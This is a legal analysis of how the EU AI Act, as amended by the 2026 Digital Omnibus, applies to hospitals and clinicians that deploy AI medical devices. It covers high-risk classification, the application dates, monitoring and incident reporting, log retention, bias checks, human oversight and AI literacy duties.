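# Hospitals and clinicians as deployers of AI medical devices under the EU AI Act

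## When a hospital is a deployer, and from what date

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers all sectors, with the heaviest duties applying to high-risk AI systems. Most of those duties fall on the companies that develop the systems, and fewer fall on the organisations that use them, such as a hospital that runs AI software on its patients' scans. Article 26 requires these organisations to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, keep its records and inform the people concerned. Article 4 also requires them to build AI literacy among staff, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks.

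Before the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2017/745 (the MDR) already required manufacturers to show that a medical device is safe and performs as they claim. A separate regulation, the IVDR, does the same for laboratory tests. An independent organisation called a notified body must check all but the lowest-risk devices before the manufacturer may sell them. Software is a medical device when its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so an AI tool for detecting tumours falls under both the MDR and the AI Act.

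The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules and rewrote the exemption for older systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026.

### Who the deployer is

A deployer is any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The Omnibus did not change either definition, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For a medical device, the provider is usually the manufacturer. According to Hogan Lovells's *EU AI Act and MDR regulate AI-enabled devices*, the provider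 is the company that takes responsibility for the finished product by selling it under its brand, even if another firm wrote the algorithm. A hospital can also become a provider, for instance by substantially changing a system.

The MDR defines a "user" as any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device. The Medical Device Coordination Group, or MDCG (2025), a body of national representatives, distinguishes this user from the AI Act's "deployer" in its guidance MDCG 2025-6, which it endorsed jointly with the AI Act's board of member states.

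Radiologists have read the term more widely. In *Guiding AI in radiology*, a statement for the European Society of Radiology, Kotter, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2025) write that any radiologist or imaging department using AI in the clinic is a deployer and has the duties of Article 26, but their earlier examples of a deployer are a hospital, a clinic and a radiology practice. Hogan Lovells holds that the deployer is whoever has authority over the system's use, regardless of who operates it, so in a hospital the institution is the deployer and the individual professional is not. *The AI Act* (2025), a commentary in *Diagnostic and Interventional Radiology*, counts individual users among the deployers in its opening, but its account of the duties deals almost entirely with healthcare organisations.

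A radiologist employed by a hospital is the user under the MDR, but she works with a lung-nodule tool under the hospital's authority, because the hospital chose the tool, signed the contract, connected it to the image archive and can switch it off. The rest of the Act also fits better if the hospital is the deployer. Under Article 26 the deployer assigns oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and under Article 4 it supports the AI literacy of its staff and of others who operate AI on its behalf. The employed radiologist is the person the hospital assigns and trains, so she can hardly be the deployer herself. A self-employed consultant who reads scans on the hospital's system is in much the same position. An imaging department normally acts under the hospital's authority too, though the term "other body" in the definition of deployer is loose enough that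 a department with its own legal identity might qualify as one.

A dermatologist in sole practice who subscribes to a skin-lesion tool, however, is both its deployer and its user, because the definition covers natural persons, her use is professional, and nobody else has authority over the system. The Society's sentence is therefore correct for a radiologist who owns the practice, but not for one who works for a hospital.

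The case is harder when a hospital doctor runs patients' images through a tool she pays for herself, without telling anyone. Under the Act's wording she is probably the deployer, since the hospital never had authority over that system. A hospital that knows about the practice and lets it continue would have more trouble denying that it is a deployer too.

### How a device becomes high-risk

Article 26 covers only high-risk systems. Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I to the Act, and that product needs a third-party conformity assessment under the same law. Annex I includes the MDR and the IVDR, and for medical devices a notified body does the assessment. In this report, "Annex I system" means a system that is high-risk under Article 6(1).

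A hospital can first check whether the software is a medical device. A note-taking or administrative program with no medical purpose is not one, and *The AI Act* generally puts such tools in the minimal-risk category. The hospital can then check whether the software is an AI system, which essentially means that it infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or other output. Diagnostic software sold by itself is the device, so it meets the condition about products. AI inside a larger machine, such as a CT scanner, meets that condition only if it is a safety component. The Omnibus narrowed that term to exclude components that serve only convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health.

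What remains is the risk class under the MDR. MDCG gives a table that links the two laws:

| Device | Notified body? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? |
|---|---|---|
| MDR class I, ordinary | No | No |
| MDR class I, sterile, measuring or reusable surgical | Yes | Yes |
| MDR classes IIa, IIb and III | Yes | Yes |
| IVDR class A, non-sterile | No | No |
| IVDR class A, sterile, and classes B, C and D | Yes | Yes |
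| In-house device under Article 5(5) | No | No |

Most software devices must be assessed by a notified body, so most AI devices are high-risk under the AI Act. A device's MDR class determines its status under the Act, but being high-risk does not raise its MDR class.

An AI system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists such uses, and the triage of emergency patients is the one that matters most to hospitals. Article 6(2) makes these systems high-risk whether or not they need assessment by a notified body. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, but a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

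Kotter and colleagues treat the Article 6(3) exception as open to radiology devices in general. The Act does not support this reading, because Article 6(3) is an exception only to Article 6(2), so a class IIa device stays high-risk however narrow its task. Kotter and colleagues make a better point when they ask the Commission to clarify whether software that moves urgent scans to the front of the radiologist's queue is comparable to emergency patient triage. Such software is already high-risk if it needs assessment by a notified body. But if it is also an Annex III system, its deployer's duties would start earlier and patients would gain some additional rights.

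### Devices that hospitals build themselves

Article 5(5) of the MDR allows a health institution to make a device and use it on its own patients, without selling it and without a notified body. A university hospital that trains a sepsis model on its own records and runs it on its own wards could rely on this provision. Under the AI Act, the hospital would be both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

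It is disputed whether such an in-house device is high-risk. The argument that it is not relies on the second condition of Article 6(1), which requires third-party assessment, because the device undergoes none. MDCG takes this view in the last row of the table. The commentary *The AI Act* cites Article 43(3) against it, which suggests that a system may be high-risk even though its maker is exempt from third-party assessment. The commentary calls for Commission guidance.

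Article 43(3) covers manufacturers who may skip notified-body assessment because they have applied harmonised standards, the official technical standards that carry a presumption of compliance. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in recital 20 of the Omnibus that this choice stays open for products with high-risk AI, wherever the product law offers it. So a high-risk product need not pass through a notified body, and the commentary is right to that extent. But its argument does not seem to extend to the in-house device, because Article 5(5) takes that device out of notified-body assessment altogether rather than letting the hospital choose the lighter of two assessment procedures.

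The MDCG reading looks stronger, but hospitals cannot treat it as settled, because the guidance is not legally binding and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of EU law. In the meantime, the commentary recommends following the high-risk requirements voluntarily. Either way, Annex III applies to an in-house system that triages emergency patients because of what the system is used for.

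If MDCG is right, a hospital would, somewhat strangely, owe the Article 26 duties for a sepsis tool that it bought and a notified body had examined, but not for one that it built itself and no outsider had checked.

### The dates

Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025, in milder wording since the Omnibus, and it covers AI systems of every risk level. Article 26 has not yet begun to apply. It belongs to the part of the Act that the legislators postponed, and Taylor Wessing, a law firm, sets out the old dates beside the new:

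| Duty | Systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | All AI systems | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 26 | Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Annex I systems, including most AI medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council said their reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For a device that is also an Annex III system, they decided that the provider follows the conformity assessment in device law. Under the wording of the new Article 113, the earlier start date seems to apply to such a device.

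Article 111(2) limits the effect of these dates. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Under Recital 39, this exemption depends on when the first unit of that type and model lawfully reached the EU market, and it covers every later unit as long as the design stays the same. A hospital could therefore buy such a tool in 2030 and still have no obligations under Article 26.

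Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. A recital in the original Act equates it in substance with "substantial modification", which means a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or that alters the intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to older devices because they never had an assessment under the AI Act in which the provider could have planned changes. Routine bug fixes presumably do not count as significant changes. That is much less certain for newly trained detection models, which AI products tend to receive.

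Read literally, the exemption also removes the AI literacy duty in Article 4, because it expressly preserves only Article 5, on prohibited practices. The legislators probably did not intend this, since Recital 39 describes freedom from "additional" obligations and the literacy duty had long been in force. A hospital would be unwise to stop training staff on the basis of the literal reading.

The second sentence of Article 111(2) requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the systems' design changes.

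Suppose that in 2026 a private and a public hospital each buy the same CT tool for finding lung nodules, a class IIa device, and both still use it in 2031. The private hospital has no duties under Article 26 if the design has not changed significantly since August 2028. It has all of them if the manufacturer replaced the detection model in 2029 and that change was significant. The public hospital has these duties in 2031 in either case, provided that the tool counts as one intended for public authorities.

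That proviso is unclear in two ways. First, the Act does not define "public authority", and some countries run their public hospitals as foundations or companies. The Act's article on fines refers to "public authorities and bodies", which may mean that "authorities" alone is the narrower term. Second, the rule depends on whom the system is intended for, not on who uses it. A nodule tool is intended for radiologists anywhere. If the manufacturer only had to expect public hospitals among its customers, a private hospital using the tool must also comply by August 2030. If the manufacturer had to design the tool specifically for public authorities, hardly any medical device qualifies, and public hospitals are exempt too. The usual reading, which covers public hospitals and exempts private ones, is a sensible guess at the rule's purpose, but the wording does not quite support it. A public hospital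 should plan for 2 August 2030.

### Fines

The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 is €15 million or, for an undertaking, 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A private hospital group with a turnover of €800 million could therefore be fined up to €24 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and since the Omnibus this also applies to somewhat larger firms, called "small mid-caps". A clinic that qualifies as a small enterprise and has a turnover of €5 million could be fined at most €150,000. When setting the amount, an authority must consider factors including the number of people affected, the damage they suffered, and whether the deployer acted negligently.

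Article 99(8) lets each member state decide to what extent its public authorities and bodies can be fined, so whether a public hospital can be fined at all depends on the country. Under the 2030 rule, a public hospital could therefore have duties for an old tool that a private hospital does not have, yet face no fine for ignoring them.

### What could still change

The Omnibus adds Article 2(13), which requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, by 2 August 2027. These acts must specify where the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 may be relaxed for Annex I systems. The Commission may relax them only where product law such as the MDR gives equal or higher protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. It cannot use this power to relax the hospital's own duties under Article 26. But it could relax the provider's duties to build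 in logging (Article 12), supply instructions (Article 13) and design for human oversight (Article 14), which the hospital relies on.

The larger change would come through the MDR. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the two device regulations (2025/0404(COD)). The proposal's full title, reproduced by Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026), shows that it would also amend the list in Annex I of the AI Act. For high-risk products in Section A of that annex, where medical devices are now, the AI Act applies in full alongside the product law. For those in Section B, Article 2(2) applies only a few provisions: the classification rule, an article on real-world testing, some final provisions and, under conditions, the rules on regulatory sandboxes. Articles 4 and 26 are not included. Moving devices to Section B would therefore end the hospital's deployer duties for Annex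 I systems. The hospital would keep those duties for systems that are high-risk only through Annex III.

Parliament had already proposed moving every law in Section A to Section B in its position of 26 March 2026 on the Omnibus, which the Portuguese institute IPN describes in *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*. According to the trade association MedTech Europe, the Council, where the member states' governments sit, insisted on parallel rules. In the end the legislators moved only the machinery law.

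MedTech Europe, the industry association, argues in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that a separate procedure for the AI part of a device would duplicate work the MDR already requires, without adding a meaningful check for the patient. It gives the example of AI-assisted pathology software for detecting cancer, whose manufacturer must already demonstrate clinical validity, follow the product after sale and manage its safety over its whole life. It makes the same argument for AI-enabled glucose monitors, where the risk to the patient is inseparable from the device. The association insists that a move to Section B would not reduce oversight.

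The German inspection association TÜV-Verband disagrees, warning that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. It has a financial interest, since some of its members earn money as notified bodies. But there are other reasons to question the claim of duplication. MDCG notes that the device regulations do not explicitly address risks specific to AI, and the AI Act already lets manufacturers include its paperwork in their MDR files.

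The argument that the AI Act duplicates existing law may hold for manufacturers, but it hardly applies to hospitals. Hogan Lovells notes that the MDR assigns no regulatory responsibilities to users, so it contains little for Article 26 to duplicate. Machinery is a discouraging precedent, because when the legislators moved it to Section B, they ordered the Commission to write the AI Act's main technical requirements and several provider duties into machinery law, but not Article 26. Hogan Lovells expects human oversight to remain a core principle for AI devices even if the proposal passes, but a principle of product design would not oblige a hospital to assign or train staff to oversee them.

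Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the revision in early December 2026, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung reported in *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*. The committee largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband's warning about exemptions from the AI Act was a response to that vote. The plenary vote was due later that month, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council must also agree before the revision becomes law. If the revision takes effect before 2 August 2028 and keeps the move to Section B, Article 26 would never start to apply to most AI medical devices.

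## Following instructions, monitoring the device and keeping logs

Most of the duties hospitals already have for the devices they use come from national law. The MDR leaves the organisation and delivery of health care to the member states and gives health institutions only a few duties, such as recording the identification codes of the highest-risk implants and meeting certain conditions when they build devices themselves. None of these MDR duties concerns an AI tool that a hospital buys to read X-rays.

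Under the MDR, manufacturers must report serious incidents, but Article 87(10) only requires member states to "encourage and enable" healthcare professionals to report them. Each country decides whether a doctor or hospital has to report.

Germany has made reporting compulsory. Its rules on using devices are in an operator ordinance, the MPBetreibV, and a revised version took effect on 20 February 2025, according to KVNachrichten's *Hygiene & Medizinprodukte* (2025). The operator is whoever is responsible for running the health facility, so a hospital's operator is normally also the deployer under the AI Act. Operators may use a device only for its intended purpose. Staff need instruction in handling it, and the operator must repeat the instruction after certain software updates, according to Kneuper's *Die neue Medizinprodukte-Betreiberverordnung* (2024). The revision also introduced checks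 for medical device software.

A second German ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit's *Medizinprodukte-Anwendermelde- und Informationsverordnung* (2021), requires anyone who operates or uses devices professionally to report a suspected serious incident to the responsible federal authority without delay. The ministry's draft, *RefE MPEUAnpV*, defines such incidents to include events that could have caused death or serious harm but did not.

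Article 26(3) of the AI Act leaves such national duties in place, so a German hospital will have to comply with both sets of rules.

### Using the tool as instructed

Suppose a German hospital buys a class IIa program that marks suspected lung nodules on adults' chest X-rays. The manufacturer states a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it marks 90 of every 100 X-rays that show a nodule. Article 26 will apply to the program from August 2028, unless it is exempt as an older system.

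Article 26(1) requires the hospital to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that it follows the tool's instructions for use. A technical measure might be a rule in the image archive that sends the tool only frontal chest X-rays of patients aged 18 or over. An organisational measure might be a list of the people who may change the settings.

Article 26(1) adds less for a German hospital than it may seem to, because the operator ordinance already requires devices to be used for their intended purpose. The commentary *The AI Act* treats this duty as already covered by the MDR, but for hospitals it comes from national law, so Article 26(1) will matter more in countries with looser rules. The content of the instructions will change everywhere, because Article 13(3) requires them to state the expected accuracy, the known circumstances that may affect it and, where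 appropriate, the performance for particular groups of patients.

### When the hospital becomes the provider

Some departures from the instructions breach Article 26(1) and can also make the hospital the provider of that specific system under Article 25, in place of the original manufacturer. The hospital's duties would then include a quality management system, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which few hospitals could manage.

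The program marks X-rays that score 0.5 or above. Suppose the hospital lowers this threshold to 0.3 to catch more nodules, accepting more false alarms. This is realistic, since *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* (2026) recommends that radiology departments adjust thresholds to local conditions when needed. Under Article 25(1)(b), a deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes its provider. If the manufacturer assessed thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 and lets customers choose among them, the hospital has only used a setting and remains a deployer. If the manufacturer fixed the threshold at 0.5 and the hospital's engineers bypassed that limit, the manufacturer did not plan for the change in the conformity assessment. The hospital is then probably the provider if the change affects the system's compliance, for instance on accuracy.

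If a hospital starts sending X-rays of ten-year-olds to software whose instructions limit it to adults, it clearly breaches Article 26(1), but it probably does not become a provider. Article 25(1)(c), on changes of intended purpose, covers only systems that were not already high-risk, and this one was. Article 25(1)(b) requires a change "to an AI system", and the hospital has not changed the software. This is odd, because changing the intended purpose then has lighter consequences for a high-risk system than for a less risky one. Article 16 of the MDR may still apply, since it places the manufacturer's obligations on anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market. A written protocol for all paediatric X-rays looks much more like such a change than one doctor's decision about a 17-year-old.

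A hospital might set up a general-purpose chatbot, which its developer never intended for medicine, so that doctors can upload chest X-rays and receive a diagnosis. This new purpose makes the chatbot high-risk, because the MDR requires a notified body to assess diagnostic software. The hospital therefore becomes the chatbot's provider under Article 25(1)(c). It might argue that the chatbot is now an in-house device, which is not high-risk under the MDCG's interpretation.

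Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, also conclude that whoever gives a general-purpose system a medical purpose takes on the provider's obligations. They warn that this new provider may have no contractual way to get the documentation it needs from the model's developer. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so a developer can avoid this duty through its terms of use. Khan and Saeed add that the developer may retrain the model, which can change its clinical behaviour without any action by the hospital.

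### Input data

Under Article 26(4), a hospital must ensure that input data are "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose, to the extent that it controls those data. The MDR has no equivalent duty for hospitals.

The relevance requirement is easy to understand, since a knee X-ray should not be sent to the nodule program. "Representative" is harder to interpret because the word normally describes a dataset, not a single X-ray. *The AI Act* interprets the duty as a check that the data meet the provider's specifications, for example on image resolution. This interpretation is workable but may be too narrow. If the manufacturer tested the program on standing patients and the hospital sends mostly bedside X-rays from intensive care, every file could meet the technical specification while the images as a whole differ from those in the test.

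A hospital controls its X-ray machines, its protocols and which images it sends to an AI system, but not who lives nearby. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), describes an imaginary oncology centre whose AI system was trained mainly on data from North American and European patients, while many of the centre's own patients are of Asian or African descent. The centre cannot retrain the model, so it warns its doctors about this weakness and records each time they override the system. Article 26(4) probably cannot require it to do much more.

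### Monitoring and suspending use

Under Article 26(5) the hospital must monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. The German operator ordinance regulates safe operation, but it does not appear to require a hospital to track how often a diagnostic program is right.

How much the hospital can learn depends on how many X-rays with nodules the program reads. Suppose 1% of chest X-rays show a nodule, and sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% after a faulty update. The table compares a large and a small hospital over six months, with probabilities calculated from the binomial distribution.

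| | 20,000 X-rays a year | 2,000 X-rays a year |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a nodule in six months | 100 | 10 |
| Expected misses at 90% sensitivity | 10 | 1 |
| Expected misses at 80% sensitivity | 20 | 2 |
| Chance of at least that many misses if sensitivity is still 90% | 0.2% | 26% |
| Possible alarm rule | 16 misses or more | 3 misses or more |
| False alarms per half-year at 90% | 4% | 7% |
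| Chance that the rule catches the fall to 80% | 87% | 32% |

The large hospital can detect the fall in performance. In the small hospital, a program that works as promised will still miss two or more nodules in about a quarter of six-month periods, so two misses are only weak evidence that it has got worse. Careful monitoring cannot change this, though a radiologist may still learn something from looking at the two images. However, a single miss is enough to make the program suspect if it overlooked a large, obvious mass.

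If the hospital has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. EU product law defines such a risk as one beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. Missing twenty cases when the manufacturer's figures imply ten would seem to qualify. During the suspension, radiologists can read the X-rays unaided while the manufacturer investigates the cause with the hospital under Article 20(2).

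### Reporting one missed diagnosis

A 58-year-old woman has a chest X-ray, and neither the AI program nor the radiologist finds anything suspicious. Eight months later, a CT scan shows advanced lung cancer, and the nodule is visible on the old X-ray.

Under device law, the hospital must first decide whether this is a suspected serious incident. The harm is serious enough, but the German definition also requires a cause in the device, such as a malfunction or inadequate information from the manufacturer. A program with 90% sensitivity misses one nodule in ten even when it works as described. The hospital should therefore check whether the image met the specifications, whether there was a recent update and whether similar nodules have gone unmarked. If it suspects a fault, it must report to the federal authority without delay. Under Article 87(11) MDR, the authority ensures that the manufacturer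 is informed of the case, and the manufacturer must then file its own report or explain why it does not consider the incident serious.

The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident includes "serious harm to a person's health". Under Article 26(5), a hospital that identifies such an incident must immediately inform first the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. For medical devices, however, Article 73(10) limits the notification of serious incidents to infringements of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The manufacturer therefore reports a missed cancer only under the MDR.

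It is less clear whether this limit also covers the hospital's own notice to the authorities, because Article 73 is mainly about providers and Article 26(5) contains no such exception. *The AI Act* sensibly suggests reporting safety incidents to the medical device authority and breaches of fundamental rights to the authority responsible under the AI Act. In the woman's case, the hospital would inform the manufacturer and send one report to the device authority.

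The AI Act would require a second report if, for instance, the hospital found that the program misses nodules far more often in patients of one ethnic origin and that this amounts to unlawful discrimination. The provider must report such an incident within 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of it. If the hospital cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the hospital itself, with the necessary adjustments.

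Device law is wider than the AI Act in one respect, because the Act's definition covers only incidents that actually lead to harm. The German duty could still apply if the radiologist had spotted the nodule that a malfunctioning program missed, since the fault could have caused serious harm.

### Logs and pooled data

Article 26(6) requires the hospital to keep the program's automatic logs that are under its control for a period appropriate to the intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the program runs on the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer may control the logs, and Article 19 then gives it a similar duty. The hospital should secure access to the logs in the contract.

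Six months is too short a time to keep logs from a nodule program. The woman's cancer was found after eight months, when a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the record of what the program did. To find misses, someone has to compare the logged output with the radiologist's report, a later scan or a biopsy, and that evidence can take a year or more to arrive. The small hospital would need five years to collect 100 X-rays with nodules. Data protection law does not allow it to keep personal data indefinitely, but it has a good argument for keeping a short record of each examination, with the software version, threshold and result, for several years.

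Five years is too long to wait to discover a faulty update, however. Ten small hospitals that pool their results would have 100 cases in six months, enough to notice a fault that affects all of them but not a fault at only one. If a new X-ray machine reduces sensitivity to 80% at a single hospital, the expected misses across the pool rise only from 10 to 11.

A small hospital can also check software updates by keeping a fixed set of X-rays with known nodules and running each new version on them before using it on patients. The imaginary centre in the guide by Dennstädt and colleagues tests its system on 100 past cases before launch. A hospital would have to select the X-rays deliberately, since 100 random ones would contain about one nodule. It cannot use old images to detect problems with a new X-ray machine, so it would need fresh ones for that.

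### Checking for bias

The same shortage of cases limits checks on groups of patients. If 10% of the large hospital's patients belong to an ethnic minority, it sees about 10 nodules in those patients in six months, no more than the small hospital sees in total.

Ethnic origin is also among the special categories of personal data that EU law protects most strictly. The original Act gave only providers a specific legal basis for using such data to detect bias. The Omnibus extended it to deployers through a new Article 4a because their actions can also cause bias, according to recital 9 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Article 4a does not oblige anyone to look for bias. A hospital that chooses to do so may use the data only where strictly necessary and where other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access, pseudonymise the data or protect them in a comparable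 way, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

Hospitals cannot pool the sensitive data because one condition bars them from transferring it to other parties. They could probably still exchange totals, such as the number of nodules and misses in each group, as long as nobody can identify a patient from them. This needs care with ten cases per hospital, because totals from so few cases might identify someone.

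### Can hospitals do this?

Solaiman and Malik (2024), in *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, argue that the Act relies too heavily on deployers to report problems. The provider decides which remaining risks are acceptable, and the hospital may then face liability for failing to notice risks it had no part in judging. They also find it unclear what counts as a "risk" or a "serious incident" in medicine, and who in a hospital is supposed to recognise one.

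Under the Act, hospitals monitor a device on the basis of the provider's instructions, so they do not have to design a monitoring programme from scratch. Article 72 also requires the provider to actively collect and analyse performance data, and manufacturers have a similar duty under the MDR. But manufacturers cannot do this alone. Only the hospital knows, for example, whether a patient turned out to have cancer, and DI Europe's *AI after deployment* reports that manufacturers depend on hospitals for clinical feedback and data on outcomes.

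Hospitals must supply information for this reason, but it does not follow that they can analyse it. The manufacturer should do most of the statistical work because it can combine results from many customers, but it has an interest in finding that its product works. Some independent pooling of results would help. The OECD's *AI in healthcare* proposes an EU registry of approved AI tools that would include post-market surveillance data.

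There is little evidence on what European hospitals do. *A multi-centre real-world evaluation of AI-assisted organ at risk contouring* (2026) provides the best count, from eight radiotherapy departments in the English health service. Six used AI to outline organs on scans. Of those six, one had an audited AI pathway for certain lung cancer treatments, and only one other reported an audit after introducing AI. The sample is small, comes from outside the EU and covers a different kind of tool, so it is weak evidence of the rate elsewhere, but it does show that hospitals can use such software routinely without auditing it.

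*How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (2025), based on interviews with 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States, found that a lack of resources was a problem everywhere. At the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, Kicky van Leeuwen argued that hospitals invest heavily in tests before launch, even though equipment, software and patients keep changing afterwards, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *ECR*. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU study in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt ready for the Act's obligations. This figure gives little reason to think that most hospitals have a monitoring system in place, although it measures confidence rather than monitoring itself.

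Professional advice goes further than the law. *ESR Essentials* (2025), with recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises hospitals to validate AI tools on their own patients and imaging protocols, even when the tools carry the CE mark. Dennstädt and colleagues write that hospitals "must" validate locally, but their table lists local validation as best practice. The table is right, since Article 26 does not mention validation before use.

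### The missing guidelines

The Commission could settle some of these questions in guidelines. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the Omnibus added Article 26 to the subjects on which Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines, but set no deadline for this item. According to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned to develop guidelines in 2026 on the obligations of providers and deployers.

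It does not appear to have issued them by early December 2026. The drafts it published in May cover transparency under Article 50 and the classification of high-risk systems under Article 6 (NSF, *Draft guidance on the implementation of the EU AI Act*, 2026). They can help a hospital decide whether its nodule program is high-risk, but not how many missed nodules should lead the hospital to suspend use.

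The guidance and template for the provider's monitoring plan under Article 72, which the Commission must publish by 2 September 2027, may matter just as much to hospitals. If the template requires manufacturers to specify which outcome data they need and to report combined results to their customers, a hospital with ten nodules in six months could compare them with those results.

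## Human oversight and AI literacy of clinical staff

Monitoring can reveal that a tool misses too many nodules, but often only months after the patients have gone home. The AI Act relies on human oversight to protect patients when their X-rays are read. This means supervision by people who can understand, question, override or stop the system. Article 26(2), as quoted in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

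The Act does not define competence, training, authority or support. For a program that marks lung nodules on chest X-rays, competence would include the ability to read an X-ray without the program, and training would cover the program's known weaknesses. A radiologist has authority if she can dismiss a mark without asking anyone. She has support if her schedule leaves time to look properly and somebody answers when she reports a fault. Article 26(3) leaves the hospital free to organise its staff when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider indicates.

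### The provider's duty and the doctor's own responsibility

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the design must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. It must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The provider can build these safeguards into the software or specify measures for the hospital to carry out.

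The provider must build the nodule program so that the radiologist can reject a mark, and the hospital must put a trained doctor in charge of that function.

Doctors are responsible to their patients under national law and professional rules. A radiologist who overlooks an obvious mass because the program did not mark it may be negligent, however well the hospital trained her. A hospital that assigns oversight to untrained staff breaches Article 26(2) even if no patient is harmed. It cannot meet that duty by stating in its policy that doctors remain responsible for their decisions.

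### Checking each result or watching trends

Article 14(4) covers both overriding a single output and monitoring the system's operation for anomalies. These tasks need different people.

A radiologist checking each result has to read the X-ray herself and be willing to disagree with the program. She may save that patient, but she sees one image at a time and is unlikely to notice a fall in sensitivity. The hospital needs someone to watch trends, which could be a medical physicist or a data analyst who can collect later diagnoses and distinguish a fault from chance. That person will usually be too late to help the patients whose nodules the program missed.

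A hospital should normally assign staff both to check individual results and to monitor trends, and decide in advance who may suspend the tool. Monitoring trends matters most for software that produces no alert for most patients. If a sepsis alarm does not sound, a doctor has no result to check, so the hospital can identify missed patients only from later records.

### Article 4 before and after July 2026

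Article 4 is less demanding than Article 26(2), but it applies to AI of every risk level and covers contractors. Cabral (2025) argued that Article 4 cannot apply to systems for which the Act creates no rights or obligations, because the definition of AI literacy refers to such rights and obligations. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, instead states that even a company whose staff use ChatGPT to write advertisements must tell them about its risks. The Commission's view fits the wording better, since Article 4 refers to "AI systems" without qualification. A hospital's AI literacy measures should therefore cover its transcription and scheduling software.

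Until July 2026, deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. They must still consider what their staff already know, and where and on whom they will use the system.

The European Union weakened the duty because, according to recital 8 of the Omnibus, stakeholders had reported that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation, and data indicated an extra burden, particularly for smaller enterprises. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft from February, would have gone further and placed a duty only on the Commission and the member states, which would have had to encourage organisations to train their staff. The EU's data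 protection board and supervisor, EDPB and EDPS (2026), had objected in January that any such public duty should complement the organisations' own duty, not replace it. The final text follows this advice, although it weakens the organisations' duty.

The new wording of Article 4 changes less in practice than it appears to. The old duty already had the qualification "to their best extent", and the European Commission had said that organisations need not measure their employees' knowledge or obtain certificates. An authority could previously ask whether a hospital's training was meant to bring staff to a sufficient level of AI literacy, but it can now ask only whether the training supports the development of that literacy. A hospital would still find it hard to defend using a single video for radiologists, porters and accountants, because Article 4 still requires it to consider context and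 prior knowledge.

### Why overseers still need to be competent

The Omnibus did not weaken Article 26(2). The article's opening words are the same in the Commission's older copy and in *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. The sentence about not guaranteeing a level of literacy applies only to "this obligation", the one in Article 4.

The Council of the EU's draft stated that the change to Article 4 would not affect the competence required by Article 26(2). The final recital 8 omits this statement. The omission probably means little, because the final law keeps a duty on organisations and a recital could only have confirmed what Article 26(2) already requires.

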